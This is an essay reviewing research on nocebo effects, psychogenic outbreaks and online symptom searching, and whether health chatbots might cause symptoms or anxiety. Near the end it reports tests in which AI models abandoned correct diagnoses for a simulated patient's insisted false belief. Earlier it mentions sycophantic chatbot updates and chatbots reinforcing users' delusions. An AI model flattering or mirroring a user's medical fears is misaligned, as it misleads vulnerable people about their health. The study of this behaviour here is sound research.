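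Other research points to recall. *Self-Reported Hindering Health Complaints of Community-Dwelling Older Persons* cites earlier findings that people named about half of their conditions when asked an open question, and more than a third only after seeing a card with examples. Clinical staff interviewed for *Online monitoring of patient self-reported adverse events in early phase clinical trials* thought patients often forgot symptoms or considered mild ones not worth mentioning.

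Symptom lists do not always increase reporting. In *Patient Participation in Monitoring Potential Adverse Drug Events*, patients recorded symptoms over a year, at first spontaneously and later with a list of predefined options. They made 71% of their entries during the spontaneous period. They may have tired of recording, or their symptoms may have cleared up before they got the list.

None of these comparisons rules out that a list also creates a few symptoms. To test that, researchers would have to ask only some people about symptoms, before any could begin. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* describes a trial that comes close. Researchers randomly chose which of 91 people about to have their first chemotherapy to ask about the side effects they expected. The odds of later nausea were about three times as high among those who were asked, but this difference may be due to chance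 (p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance). Asking did not significantly increase side effects overall.

On this evidence, the chatbot's question more likely made the man notice or mention a tingle he already had than caused a new one. Such questions can be medically useful, because patients leave out important symptoms, but this one may still frighten him.

### Who is most susceptible

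Some people respond readily to many kinds of suggestion, such as that their arm is growing lighter and will rise by itself. Researchers measure this trait, *suggestibility*, with questionnaires and tests from hypnosis research. In *Trait responsiveness to verbal suggestions predicts nocebo responding*, Stein, Heller and colleagues (2024) combined 13 correlations between suggestibility and nocebo responses from ten papers. The average correlation was 0.21 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.37), so suggestibility accounts for only about 4% (0.21 squared) of the differences between people in nocebo responses.

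The correlation between suggestibility and nocebo responses was 0.39 in the better-designed studies, which means suggestibility accounted for about 15% of the variation in responses. In the studies that had a control condition, the correlation was 0.18 and could have been due to chance. These studies can best separate a nocebo effect from symptoms that would have occurred anyway, so it is uncertain how much suggestibility contributes to the nocebo effect.

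People who already have symptoms may be more susceptible to suggestion. *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect* found that nocebo side effects correlated with the symptoms participants reported beforehand (0.64) and with how anxious they generally were (0.47). The first correlation is hard to interpret, because someone who aches at the start will probably still ache at the end, even without any suggestion.

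The evidence on anxiety is conflicting. In the Vitatril experiment, state anxiety did not change the size of the effect, contrary to the meta-analysis that Xanthos describes. Verrender and colleagues found no significant link with state or general anxiety. In an experiment with 86 chronic pain patients, 43% reported more pain during sham stimulation, and their responses were associated with hypochondria and a tendency to amplify bodily sensations. People with these traits would be the greatest concern in conversations with a chatbot. But the experiment had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many patients would have reported more pain without the suggestion.

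Sex and personality do not reliably predict who is susceptible either. Some of the reviews collected in *Risk factors associated with nocebo effects* report stronger nocebo effects in women, or in people who are pessimistic or neurotic, but another concludes that personal traits do not predict the effect consistently across symptoms. Gender made no significant difference in the Vitatril experiment. A developer who wanted to warn only susceptible users would have little basis for identifying them.

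### From the laboratory to a chatbot

In most of these experiments, the suggestion concerned something happening to the participants, who had swallowed a capsule, put on a headset or sat between two antennas. A chatbot gives its users only information, and the documentary about wireless technology showed that frightening information can change what people believe without giving them symptoms.

But a man who thinks he may have a brain tumour also believes that something is happening to his body. Verrender and colleagues could show half of their participants a silent meter to prove that the signal was off, but nobody can use a meter to show him that he has no tumour. If fearing an illness can cause symptoms the way believing in an exposure can, a chatbot's warning might affect him more than the documentary affected healthy volunteers, though none of these experiments tested this.

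The study most similar to using a chatbot, among those Stein and colleagues collected on suggestibility, used only written suggestions. The researchers measured how often 90 people who had recovered from COVID-19 reported lapses of memory and attention. More suggestible participants responded more strongly to the suggestions. The participants read about the possible effects of an illness they had really had, as a chatbot user might, but the researchers had written the text for everyone in advance.

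Chatbot users also tend to start with a symptom, whereas many of the experiments used healthy people, and Saunders and colleagues excluded anyone whose symptoms were already severe. A chatbot may therefore do more to change how users interpret a sensation than to cause one. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* describes an online experiment in which 690 adults imagined taking a fictitious medicine. Those who blamed a symptom on the medicine had about eight times the odds of saying they would stop taking it. This is only a correlation in an imagined scenario, but it suggests that what people think caused a symptom can affect what they do about it, even if the symptom is no worse.

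Saunders et al. and Verrender et al. measured symptoms within about an hour of the suggestion, and most were mild. Someone who consults a chatbot every night for a month might receive dozens of suggestions, each based on what they reported the night before. This repetition could strengthen the effect, or the effect could wear off if the person keeps checking their body and finds nothing wrong.

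## Outbreaks in which symptoms spread from person to person

In outbreaks of mass psychogenic illness, people have had much worse symptoms than in the nocebo experiments, bad enough to disrupt school or work, sometimes for years. These outbreaks are the best evidence that suggestion can do serious harm outside a laboratory. But nobody controls what people see or hear during an outbreak, so it is much harder than in an experiment to show that suggestion caused the symptoms.

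*The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* describes two main forms of outbreak. In the anxious form, a group that suddenly feels threatened develops symptoms such as dizziness, headache or rapid breathing, which usually pass within a day. In the motor form, people develop abnormal movements or have trouble walking or speaking. These symptoms come on gradually and can take months to fade.

### How investigators identify an outbreak

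An outbreak often begins with a bad smell or a suspicious substance, so investigators have to work out whether a poison or the fear of one made people ill. The Hospitalist describes how British researchers did this for 280 chemical incidents. They looked for five features:

- bodily symptoms
- an existing social connection between at least two of the people affected
- spread from one person to another
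- a belief among those affected, or their parents, that some outside agent was responsible
- symptoms that did not fit any exposure likely at the time

The researchers classified 19 incidents as probable or highly probable mass psychogenic illness, or 7% of all incidents and 16% of those in which people reported symptoms.

Most disputes concern the last feature. Doctors often use the label *mass psychogenic illness* when they find no medical cause, and under one definition, in *Characteristics of Adolescents Affected by Mass Psychogenic Illness Outbreaks in Schools*, they therefore assume a psychological one. But investigators can test only for causes they have thought of. The other features can also occur in a poisoning, since pupils who know each other breathe the same air and drink the same water. Recovery after a school closes does little to distinguish the two explanations, because closing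 it separates pupils from the building as well as from one another. The first person to fall ill also sometimes has a physical illness, according to *Mass Psychogenic Illness*.

Doctors can diagnose these outbreaks with more confidence when they can test the symptom itself. In an outbreak among ten teenage girls at a school in North Carolina, doctors recorded the brain activity of four girls while filming them and found that their seizures were not epileptic. Most of the girls' symptoms cleared up after a two-week holiday, but more than half of the girls had taken epilepsy drugs. Overlooking a real poison could be much worse than giving unnecessary drugs.

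### Le Roy, 2011–2012

Between August 2011 and January 2012, 19 students at the junior-senior high school in Le Roy, New York, suddenly developed movements resembling *tics*, the brief, repeated movements or sounds typical of Tourette syndrome. Eighteen were girls. Six students also had other symptoms, such as fainting or episodes that looked like seizures.

Owens's *Three of the original 12 students with tic-like symptoms in Le Roy* summarises the New York State Department of Health's investigation of the first 12 cases, all of them girls. Doctors diagnosed eight of the girls with *conversion disorder*, an older term for functional neurological symptoms attributed to psychological causes. Three had pre-existing conditions. In interviews, the department found no common exposure except the school itself, and it thought that an environmental cause would not have affected only girls, or affected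 them at such different times. It also ruled out illegal drugs. Seven girls had received the vaccine Gardasil, but in six of them the symptoms began more than a year after the last dose.

The department also found significant sources of stress in 11 of the 12 girls. Jonathan Mink, a neurologist whose centre saw most of the students, later counted clear stressors in only 10 of the 19. These counts are weak evidence for or against stress as a cause, because doctors who look for stress in a teenager's life will often find some.

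Some parents rejected the diagnosis. The environmental activist Erin Brockovich suggested that the cause might be a train derailment in 1970. According to Good Morning America, the derailment had spilled cyanide and an industrial solvent within about three miles of the school. BTPM (2012), the local public broadcaster, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency believed from earlier data that the site was not hazardous. *N.Y. school with sick teens not toxic* (2012) reported that further tests of the school's air, soil and water that June found nothing that could explain the symptoms. Two students who had not improved still sued the school district, alleging that toxins were responsible. No set of tests can exclude every toxin, but a spill four decades earlier would be a strange explanation for cases that began within a few months of each other and were almost all in girls.

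It is less clear how the symptoms spread. The students did not all belong to one social group at first, but many posted videos or detailed descriptions of their symptoms online. In University at Buffalo's *What's Causing "Conversion Disorder" in LeRoy?* (2012), the neurologist David Lichter says it is difficult to know whether media attention spread the illness. He thinks constant discussion of other possible causes made people more anxious and led some families to delay or abandon treatment. Students who accepted the diagnosis and continued treatment improved, while some of the others got worse. But families may also have doubted the diagnosis because their child wasn't getting better.

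At the last follow-up, five of the 19 students had no symptoms and six had improved by more than 85%. Mink notes that the improvement coincided with a decline in media attention. It also coincided with treatment for anxiety and depression, so the cause of the recovery is uncertain too.

### Tic-like behaviours and online videos

At Le Roy, the students could see one another. Several years later, similar symptoms appeared in young people who had never met.

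Clinics that treat Tourette syndrome began to see many teenagers and young adults with functional symptoms that resemble tics, called *functional tic-like behaviours*. At one children's tic clinic, these patients rose from 2% of referrals in 2018 to 36% in 2021 (Casaletto, Morse and colleagues, 2026, *Update on the Pathophysiology and Management of Tics*). Changes in who gets referred could explain some of that rise. But a population study in England also found a more than fourfold increase in teenage girls developing tic-like behaviours during the pandemic (described in Cavanna, Spini and colleagues, 2024, *Functional Tic-like Behaviors*). The numbers appear to have fallen since peaking in about 2022.

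Many of the patients had watched videos of people with tics. Popular TikTok videos about Tourette syndrome tended to show large arm movements, swearing and self-injury. Specialists considered these symptoms atypical of the condition, but many of the new patients had them. All six teenage girls in one case series had watched the same British TikTok creator, and some made her movements and sounds. The expectation theory predicts this resemblance between the patients' symptoms and those in the videos.

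In Germany, doctors linked many cases of Tourette-like behavior to *Gewitter im Kopf* ("Thunderstorm in the Brain"), a YouTube channel whose host says he has severe Tourette syndrome. *What distinguishes patients with mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* (Fremer, Szejko and colleagues, 2023) compared 32 of these patients with 1,032 people who had Tourette syndrome or another chronic tic disorder.

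| | Patients linked to the channel | Patients with Tourette syndrome or chronic tics |
|---|---|---|
| Average age when symptoms began | 19.2 | 7.0 |
| Female | 50% | 23% |
| Obscene or socially inappropriate symptoms | 97% | 28% |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 9% | 45% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder or behaviour | 47% | 72% |
| Feel an urge beforehand | 84% | 68% |
| Can suppress the symptoms | 84% | 85% |
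| Anxiety | 41% | 31% |
| Depression | 31% | 23% |

Only the differences in the first five rows were statistically significant. Mink had argued that the Le Roy movements were not tics, partly because the students felt no urge beforehand and could not suppress them, but neither feature distinguished the two groups in the German comparison.

The way symptoms develop also helps distinguish functional tic-like behaviours from Tourette syndrome. Tourette syndrome usually begins with simple tics, such as blinking, and changes over years. Functional tic-like behaviours often appear within hours or days, involve complex movements of the arms and body, and peak within a month. But nearly half of the German patients already had Tourette syndrome. In a 2022 poll, only half of Tourette specialists were confident that they could tell the conditions apart, even after attending lectures on the subject.

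### What happened to the German patients

Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness*, interviewed 30 of 53 patients from the same clinic, or their caregivers, about 26 months, on average, after the patients' first assessment. Nineteen (63%) had improved, seven (23%) had recovered fully, four (13%) were unchanged and none had got worse. The patients or caregivers judged these outcomes themselves, and the other 23 patients may have done better or worse.

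Patients who had cut their time on social media improved by 73% on average, compared with 65% for those who had increased it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hartung and colleagues suggest that videos may trigger the symptoms without keeping them going, although they did not ask whether patients still watched videos about tics. If the same were true of chatbots, someone whose symptoms began during a conversation might still have them after they stopped using the chatbot.

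Accepting the diagnosis made no significant difference either, contrary to Lichter's impression at Le Roy. But patients who waited longer to see the specialists improved less (correlation −0.44). A chatbot that agreed with a teenager that she had Tourette syndrome might prolong that wait. However, patients who came late may already have had more stubborn symptoms, so the correlation does not show that delay itself impairs recovery.

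### Did the videos cause the symptoms?

The share of patients who report having seen tics on social media varies widely. It was 27 of 28 at a Danish clinic, about half of 105 patients at a clinic in Birmingham, England, and almost 60% of 294 patients in an international registry. Many patients did not report watching such videos, so the videos cannot be the whole explanation.

These percentages also don't show that the videos caused symptoms in the patients who watched them. That depends on how many similar young people without symptoms had seen the same videos. If 40% of them had, the odds of having seen a video would be 2.25 times as high among patients (60 to 40) as among the others (40 to 60). If 60% of the others had, there would be no association. A case series describes patients without a comparison group, so it can't be used to distinguish these possibilities. Someone who starts to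 twitch may also look for videos about twitching, or remember them better when a doctor asks.

*A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors* (Gary, Shaw and McGuire, 2026) describes a Birmingham study that compared 66 patients with functional tics to 44 patients with other functional movement disorders. Nearly half of the patients with tics had seen tic-related content, compared with none of the others. But symptoms had begun at an average age of 21 in the patients with tics and 39 in the others, and people without tics have less reason to watch videos about them. None of the 39 studies in the review followed both patients and a comparison group forward in time.

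The pandemic brought isolation and stress, and doctors became better at recognising the condition, but neither explains why the German outbreak began in spring 2019, before the pandemic. Germany also had an unusually high share of male patients. Researchers attribute this to the best-known German creator being a man, while those in other countries were women. Fremer and colleagues included only patients who resembled the channel's host, so the German patients' resemblance to him is less informative than it looks.

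The videos probably contributed to some cases, especially by shaping which movements and words appeared. But most people who watch such videos presumably never develop tics, and the patients were often already vulnerable. All but three of the 30 patients in the German follow-up had a history of another functional or psychiatric condition.

### From a crowd to a chatbot

Patients in the German outbreak apparently developed their symptoms from watching a stranger on a screen, which weakens the objection that these outbreaks can't be compared with chatbots because symptoms need a crowd to spread. But the patients could see and hear him, whereas a text chatbot doesn't show its users anyone who is ill. Watching someone fall ill can produce symptoms in the laboratory, but none of these outbreaks shows that a written description could produce complex tics. It seems more plausible that one could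 produce vaguer symptoms, such as dizziness or tingling.

A private conversation also lacks the friends, nurses and reporters whose attention may have kept the Le Roy outbreak going. But nobody else is there to disagree with the chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which is about delusions, uses its title phrase to describe a user whose sycophantic chatbot reinforces their beliefs. A chatbot that kept proposing new causes for a symptom might also have an effect like the one Lichter attributes to news coverage of Le Roy.

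The large number of chatbot users matters more than the fact that they are not together in a crowd. If one in 100,000 of the about 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week developed a symptom because of a reply, that would be 3,000 people a week. This rate is invented, and the true one could be zero. The people affected would live in different places and see different doctors, so nobody might notice. Their cases would be separate nocebo effects rather than mass psychogenic illness under the British researchers' criteria, because they would have no social connection and would not catch the symptom from one another.

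Chatbot answers about a symptom such as headaches also depend partly on what each user writes, whereas everyone who watches a video sees the same movements. This variation should make a large cluster of one distinctive symptom less likely, unless the chatbot often mentions that symptom.

### Has a chatbot caused an outbreak?

As of early December 2026, no published report appears to have traced an outbreak of bodily symptoms to a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 papers into five categories, none of which covers such outbreaks. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because scattered cases would be hard to detect and the review looked for harms to mental health.

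The nearest parallel involves delusions. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm submitted to a support group. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update to its GPT-4o model had made it excessively sycophantic. But the timing may also reflect growing chatbot use and the fact that the group began collecting reports in August, when people would have been most likely to report recent harm. Morrin and colleagues do not claim that the update caused the harm. Their data would also be a poor guide to bodily symptoms, because the form for friends and relatives listed harms such as anxiety and addiction but no physical symptoms.

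An outbreak caused by a chatbot would be easiest to recognise if it involved an unusual symptom and followed a change to the software. Suppose that, after an update, a chatbot starts asking people with headaches whether they have a metallic taste in their mouth. Doctors in several countries then see more patients with both symptoms. If the chatbot were responsible, the increase should occur mainly among its users and not among users of other chatbots, and it should come later in countries that received the update later. In conversation records, the chatbot should usually have mentioned the taste before the user did. New cases should become rarer once the company reverses the update.

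A contaminated medicine could produce the same two symptoms, but it would also affect people who had never used the chatbot. News coverage would make the cause harder to identify, because people could get the idea from a headline and doctors would start asking about the symptoms. If the symptom were as common as tiredness, even a large increase might go unnoticed.

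## What searching for symptoms online did to anxiety before chatbots

People were looking up their symptoms online long before chatbots could discuss them, and as with a chatbot, they could do it alone and at any hour. Researchers who studied these searches mostly measured anxiety. Their findings therefore help predict whether a chatbot would make a man with a headache fear a tumour, but provide little evidence about whether it would give him a new symptom, such as a tingling hand.

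### From "headache" to "brain tumour"

In *Cyberchondria* (2009), White and Horvitz studied how searches about common symptoms turn into searches about serious illnesses. They first looked at what a searcher would find. For each of three symptoms, they picked two harmless causes and a serious one, then measured how often pages about the symptom mentioned each cause in a sample of 40 million web pages and in the top ten results from both Microsoft's search engine and its medical website. The percentages below are the serious illness's share of the mentions.

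| Symptom | Serious illness | Web pages in general | Search engine | Medical website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain | Heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

Search results for headache mentioned brain tumours as often as caffeine withdrawal, although only about 1 in 10,000 Americans develops a brain tumour in a given year. Ten pages per symptom is a tiny sample, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the search engine gave the serious illness more weight for all three symptoms.

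Many people also misread search results. White and Horvitz surveyed 515 Microsoft employees, and 78% said they had at some time read the order of search results as a ranking of illnesses from most to least likely. Nearly a quarter did so often or always. About a quarter also thought something they read online had led them to book a medical appointment they would not otherwise have made. Of these, 73% said the appointment reassured them that their worries were unjustified. White and Horvitz assumed the rest had a condition that warranted the visit, though some may have gone on worrying without one.

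The researchers examined 11 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them. In 11,158 sessions, 8,732 people had searched for one of 12 common symptoms. A program checked whether each person went on to search for a harmless explanation or for a serious illness linked to the symptom. The researchers called a move to a serious illness an *escalation*. The program counted escalations in 5.3% of sessions and searches for harmless explanations in 7.4%.

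These figures are too low, because the program recognised only a short list of illnesses for each symptom. White and Horvitz read 250 of the sessions in which the program had found neither outcome, and estimated from them that about 33% of all sessions contained an escalation and 25% a harmless explanation. But the 33% includes sessions in which the person typed the illness before the symptom or together with it, so the search is very unlikely to have given them the idea. Without those sessions, the share is about a fifth.

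Escalation usually took more than one step. On average, people searched for the serious illness a little over two minutes after searching for the symptom, and they looked at more pages first than people who settled on a harmless cause. White and Horvitz suggest that each extra page gave people another chance to come across something frightening. Alternatively, people who were already worried may have read more.

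The browsing records show what people typed but not how they felt, so finding out whether searching makes people anxious takes an experiment. Someone who searches for "headache" and then "brain tumour" may be curious or have a relative with a tumour. White and Horvitz acknowledged this, and for their study they broadened "cyberchondria" to cover a heightened interest in serious illness as well as fear of it.

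### Experiments with opposite results

In *Do Dr. Google and Health Apps Have (Comparable) Side Effects?*, Jungmann and colleagues (2020) asked 147 people, nearly all students, to hyperventilate, which can cause dizziness and tingling. They then randomly assigned each person to google the causes of the sensations, use a medical app to diagnose them, or wait. Compared with those who waited, people who googled or used the app had stronger negative feelings, were more anxious about their health and felt more need to see a doctor. Google and the app had similar effects. The result is more striking because participants presumably knew that the breathing exercise had caused their sensations.

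In a much larger study, *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) found no such effect. They gave 5,000 American adults a description of a health problem, fewer than 50 words long, and asked them to imagine that a close family member had it. Participants listed the three diagnoses they thought most likely, chose how urgently to seek care and rated how anxious they would be. They then searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes and answered again. Their average anxiety rating was 3.3 out of 5 both times. The share who named the right diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%, and participants judged urgency about as accurately as before.

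The results most likely differ because participants in the larger study had no symptom of their own. Reading that tingling can mean something serious gives a person whose fingers tingle a reason to keep checking the sensation and wondering what it means, but someone reading about an imaginary relative has no sensation to check. Levine and Mehrotra also asked participants how anxious they *would* be, so the ratings may reflect how serious they judged the case to be rather than how they felt at the time. The ratings fit this interpretation. Anxiety averaged 2.6 for problems that needed no doctor and 3.9 for emergencies, and most participants had little reason to change their rating because 85% kept their original diagnosis after searching. The average could also have stayed the same because some people became calmer while others became more afraid.

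Jungmann and colleagues' result might also come partly from attention to the body rather than from anything participants read. Someone describing dizziness to an app has to keep thinking about it, whereas someone in the comparison group, who is told to wait, can let their mind wander while it fades. A further group that wrote about their sensations without looking anything up would have helped to separate the two effects. Other researchers criticised the finding about the app in a published letter. The reply, *The Importance of Independent Empirical Evidence*, asked the critics to support their claims with data.

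Improvements in search engines probably do not explain why the two experiments' results conflict, because the experiments appeared within about a year of each other. Levine and Mehrotra do point out that search engines had begun to show health information curated by major medical centres, which might make searching less alarming than it was in 2009.

### Searching about one's own symptoms

If what matters is having the symptom, people who search for their own complaints should become more anxious. In *Cyberchondriasis*, Pollklas, Widemann and colleagues at the University of Cologne asked 79 students to name a bodily symptom that concerned them and google it for five minutes as they normally would. Most named an ache or pain, a stomach problem or a headache. Their average concern rose from 2.68 to 3.17 on a six-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation.

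Frightening websites do not seem to have caused the anxiety. The researchers recorded 32 of the searches, and only two participants visited a page that exaggerated how serious the symptom was, such as a forum thread about worst cases. Half of the 32 clicked on the first result, and most read ordinary consumer health pages. This suggests that accurate, unsensational information can worry people, which would matter for chatbots because they also mostly write in a sober tone.

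However, the experiment had no comparison group that didn't search. One of the four questions about concern was how much the symptom was on the person's mind, and reading about anything for five minutes will put it on a person's mind. Being asked twice about a worrying symptom might also have raised the scores. The rise of half a standard deviation therefore probably overestimates the effect of the searching itself.

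The most realistic test, *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (Martin, Quaye and colleagues, 2019), found no increase in anxiety. It recruited 300 people with new, non-urgent symptoms in two emergency departments in Baltimore. While they waited, a third used Google normally, a third used it without its special health features, such as boxes of information checked by doctors, and a third did not search. Median anxiety fell from 25 to 15 on a 30-point scale in both the normal Google group and the group that did not search. It stayed at 20 in the group that used Google without the health features.

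This trial counts against the idea that searching about one's own symptom always causes fear, but it could easily have missed a short-lived effect. The researchers did not measure anxiety again until patients had seen a clinician, who may have dispelled any fear the search had caused. Nearly half of the patients had also looked up their symptoms before they came in, including half of the group that did not search during the trial. Anxiety did not fall in the group without the health features, but this may be due to chance, because the researchers compared each group only with its own starting point. Some of the researchers worked for Google, whose search engine they were testing.

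The pages people find may explain some of the variation. Pollklas and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and Brown in which people with high or low health anxiety spent about 15 minutes searching for information on one of their own symptoms. Both groups said their anxiety had risen after they read about especially serious causes, and the health-anxious participants were more likely to search for such causes. But participants rated their anxiety from memory, so they may have reported how they thought a frightening page should have affected them. Memory and expectation may also explain why surveys disagree so widely. In one survey, 15% of people said that looking things up had made them more anxious about their health, compared with 73% in another.

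A short online search about a current sensation probably makes some people more worried for a while. The evidence comes mainly from students, and it is unclear how long the worry lasts.

### Why the correlations look so strong

Surveys show a more consistent link than the experiments do. A 2019 meta-analysis by McMullan and colleagues, summarised by Pollklas and colleagues, found that health anxiety had a correlation of 0.34 with searching for health information and 0.62 with cyberchondria. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues, 2021) combined seven studies with 3,069 participants and found almost the same correlation for cyberchondria, 0.63. How much people search is therefore associated with about 12% of the variation in health anxiety, and cyberchondria with about 38%.

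Part of that gap comes from the questionnaires. Yang and Xu, in *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life*, reviewed 87 studies and found that about 90% measured cyberchondria with the Cyberchondria Severity Scale or a shortened version of it. Some of the full scale's 33 questions ask about behaviour, such as searching for the same thing repeatedly. Others ask how often searching leaves the person worried or panicky, or makes them feel that they need a doctor's reassurance. Questionnaires about health anxiety also ask about worry over illness, so someone who worries a lot about their health will score high on both, even if they search no more than anyone else.

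An example with partly invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of a cyberchondria score reflects how much people search, which has the correlation of 0.34 with health anxiety that McMullan and colleagues found. The other half reflects how distressed searching makes them, and has a correlation of 0.70 with health anxiety because the questions are so similar. If the two halves have a correlation of 0.40 with each other and count equally, the correlation between the whole score and health anxiety is

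(0.34 + 0.70) ÷ √(2 + 2 × 0.40) ≈ 0.62

This equals the published figure, although the correlation between searching itself and health anxiety is still only 0.34. The overlap may not explain the whole difference, because compulsive searching may really be more closely tied to anxiety than ordinary searching is. Nicolai, Moshagen and colleagues (2022), in *The role of base-rate neglect in cyberchondria and health anxiety*, describe the boundary between the two concepts as fuzzy, and researchers still disagree on whether cyberchondria is a separate condition or a form of health anxiety.

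Researchers also disagree on what the scale should include. The original version has questions about mistrust of doctors, which many of them think measure something other than cyberchondria. *Trends in the Implementation of the Cyberchondria Severity Scale* (Powell and Calderon-Smith, 2026) reviewed 117 articles and found that 36% used the original scale and 32% used a 12-question version without the mistrust questions. Nearly all the rest used other variants. So two studies of "cyberchondria" may not have measured quite the same thing.

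### Which comes first

A correlation could arise because searching makes people anxious, because anxious people search more, or because a new illness leads to both. All 87 studies in Yang and Xu's review surveyed people only once, so none can separate these possibilities. Some researchers overlook this. In *Bidirectional links between cyberchondria and health anxiety in Tunisian students*, Guidara, Hadrich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 283 students once and found a correlation of 0.325, which does not show which causes the other.

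Repeated surveys of the same people can be more informative, because they show whether anxious people later search more and whether people who search a lot later become more anxious. *The curious case of cyberchondria* (te Poel and colleagues, 2016) analysed the largest of these, a Dutch study of 5,322 people aged 16 to 93. Its four surveys took place between December 2013 and June 2014 (Hartmann, Tanis and Baumgartner, 2014, *The role of online health information for individuals with health anxiety*).

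People with more health anxiety searched more. Te Poel and colleagues also reported initial evidence that anxiety led to more searching, and searching to more anxiety, among people whose health anxiety was below the clinical range at the start. They did not find this loop in people whose health anxiety was already at a clinical level.

That last result is surprising, because doctors worry most about people with severe health anxiety. The study included fewer of them, so a real effect would have been harder to detect, and people who are already very anxious have less room to get worse. The researchers suggest that searching might keep severe anxiety going without raising it, which would fit the cycle of reassurance and renewed doubt. Surveys about two months apart would also miss a fear that lasted only a few days.

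Later studies have been smaller. Zheng, Kim and colleagues, in *Exploring developmental trajectory of cyberchondria over time*, examined how health anxiety and searching contribute to cyberchondria. They surveyed 1,271 people in China in June 2021, but only 654 remained by August. The results could mislead if the people who dropped out were the least or most worried. Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Health anxiety and information-seeking in the digital age*, surveyed 400 people twice over six months and found that cyberchondria was greater in people who felt vulnerable to illness, who trusted online information and who felt overloaded by it.

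### What a chatbot changes

A chatbot gives the man with the headache one answer, where a search engine would have given him a page of links to choose from. This could spare him some fear, since he doesn't have to read page after page or guess from the order of the results which illness is likelier. It might also reduce the overload that Luo and colleagues linked to cyberchondria. But if the answer puts too much weight on tumours, he has no other results to balance it.

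A single answer can also state the odds, as White and Horvitz proposed search engines should. An experiment by Nicolai and colleagues suggests that this would help some people more than others. They gave 368 participants short descriptions of people and asked how likely each person was to have a brain tumour rather than a tension headache or, in a version unrelated to health, to be a computer scientist rather than a lawyer. They also told participants how common the tumour or profession was in the group, either 30% or 70%. People tend to give such background rates too little weight, which is called *base-rate neglect*. Presenting the rate immediately before the judgement reduced this mistake in people with little cyberchondria or health anxiety, but not in those with elevated levels. The rates were far higher than the real risk of a tumour and the patients were fictional, so the result may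 not hold for a real headache. If it does, telling the man that his risk is 1 in 10,000 would help less if he were already prone to health anxiety.

How much users trust the answer could matter as well. humanstress.ca's *Greater healthy anxiety linked to more frequent health information search* describes an experiment by Baumgartner and Hartmann in which people read health information that appeared to come either from a public health service or from a user of an online forum. Health-anxious readers worried more than others only when they thought it came from the health service. Search results usually show where information comes from, whereas a chatbot may blend both kinds of source into one fluent reply. An anxious user who trusts the chatbot as much as an official website might be more frightened by a forum rumour in its reply than by the same rumour on the forum.

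The search studies have no real equivalent to a chatbot's follow-up questions. White and Horvitz noted that a few typed search words give almost no information about a person's age or medical history, which a doctor would use to rule out rare illnesses. A chatbot can ask for this information, but it can also name a serious illness in its first reply. In the browsing records, the researchers counted an escalation only when people typed the name of the serious illness themselves, usually after reading for a while.

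A chatbot's memory could make a fear last longer. In White and Horvitz's records, 480 people (5.5%) at some point began a session on another subject and ended up searching again for a serious illness that had come up before. They returned to the illness on their own, but a chatbot with memory might bring it up for them. It could also detect that someone keeps asking the same question and respond to the worry instead of answering again.

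White and Horvitz also described a feedback loop in search engines. If worried people click on frightening results, the engine may treat their clicks as a sign of relevance and rank those pages higher for everyone. The loop between a chatbot and its user can stay within one conversation, so its effects would be harder to see in average user behaviour.

For these reasons, neither the rise in anxiety that Jungmann and colleagues found nor the lack of one in Levine and Mehrotra's study necessarily applies to chatbots. The studies also compared searching with waiting or with not having searched yet, but many people who ask a chatbot about a headache would otherwise have used a search engine. If a chatbot worried them half as much as a search would have, switching to it would reduce their worry overall, unless they then asked at least twice as often.

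## Tests of whether chatbots adopt the illness or the alarm a user brings

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can argue with it, which isn't possible with a page of search results. If the man with the headache insists that something must be seriously wrong, the chatbot may repeat that most headaches are harmless, or it may start to agree with him. Researchers have tested this by changing what a user believes, or how the user words a question, while keeping the medical facts the same. These tests examine the first step of the argument, whether the chatbot mirrors the user's fear, but not whether symptoms or anxiety follow.

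### Insisting on a wrong diagnosis

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, ran an unusually detailed test of belief adoption. They took 1,391 cases from medical exam questions and case reports and rewrote each one as a patient's own account. Nine AI models, one at a time, played the clinician, and a language model played the patient. After reading the account, the clinician model ranked the five likeliest diagnoses. The patient then sent three more messages, insisting each time on the same belief, which was one of the following:

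- the correct diagnosis
- a wrong diagnosis from the case's original answer options
- a real disease unrelated to the case
- a problem with an unrelated organ
- an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome"

These messages added no symptoms or test results, so they gave no medical grounds for a model's answers to shift towards a false belief.

The simulated patient argued in one of four ways. In the anxious version, the patient had been up all night reading forums and health websites. In another, the patient could not face the model's diagnosis and pushed for one that sounded more manageable. In the third, the patient reported that other AI systems disagreed, and in the fourth, the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had repeatedly dismissed. For comparison, the researchers added a patient who accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions, and one who said the diagnosis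 didn't feel right but never suggested another.

By the end, models had adopted the false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, excluding those where the belief was about an organ rather than a diagnosis. The rate was 32.1% when the belief was one of the original answer options. If a man with a harmless headache believed he had a brain tumour, his belief would probably belong in that group, because tumours also cause headaches and an exam question about his headache could easily list one as an option.

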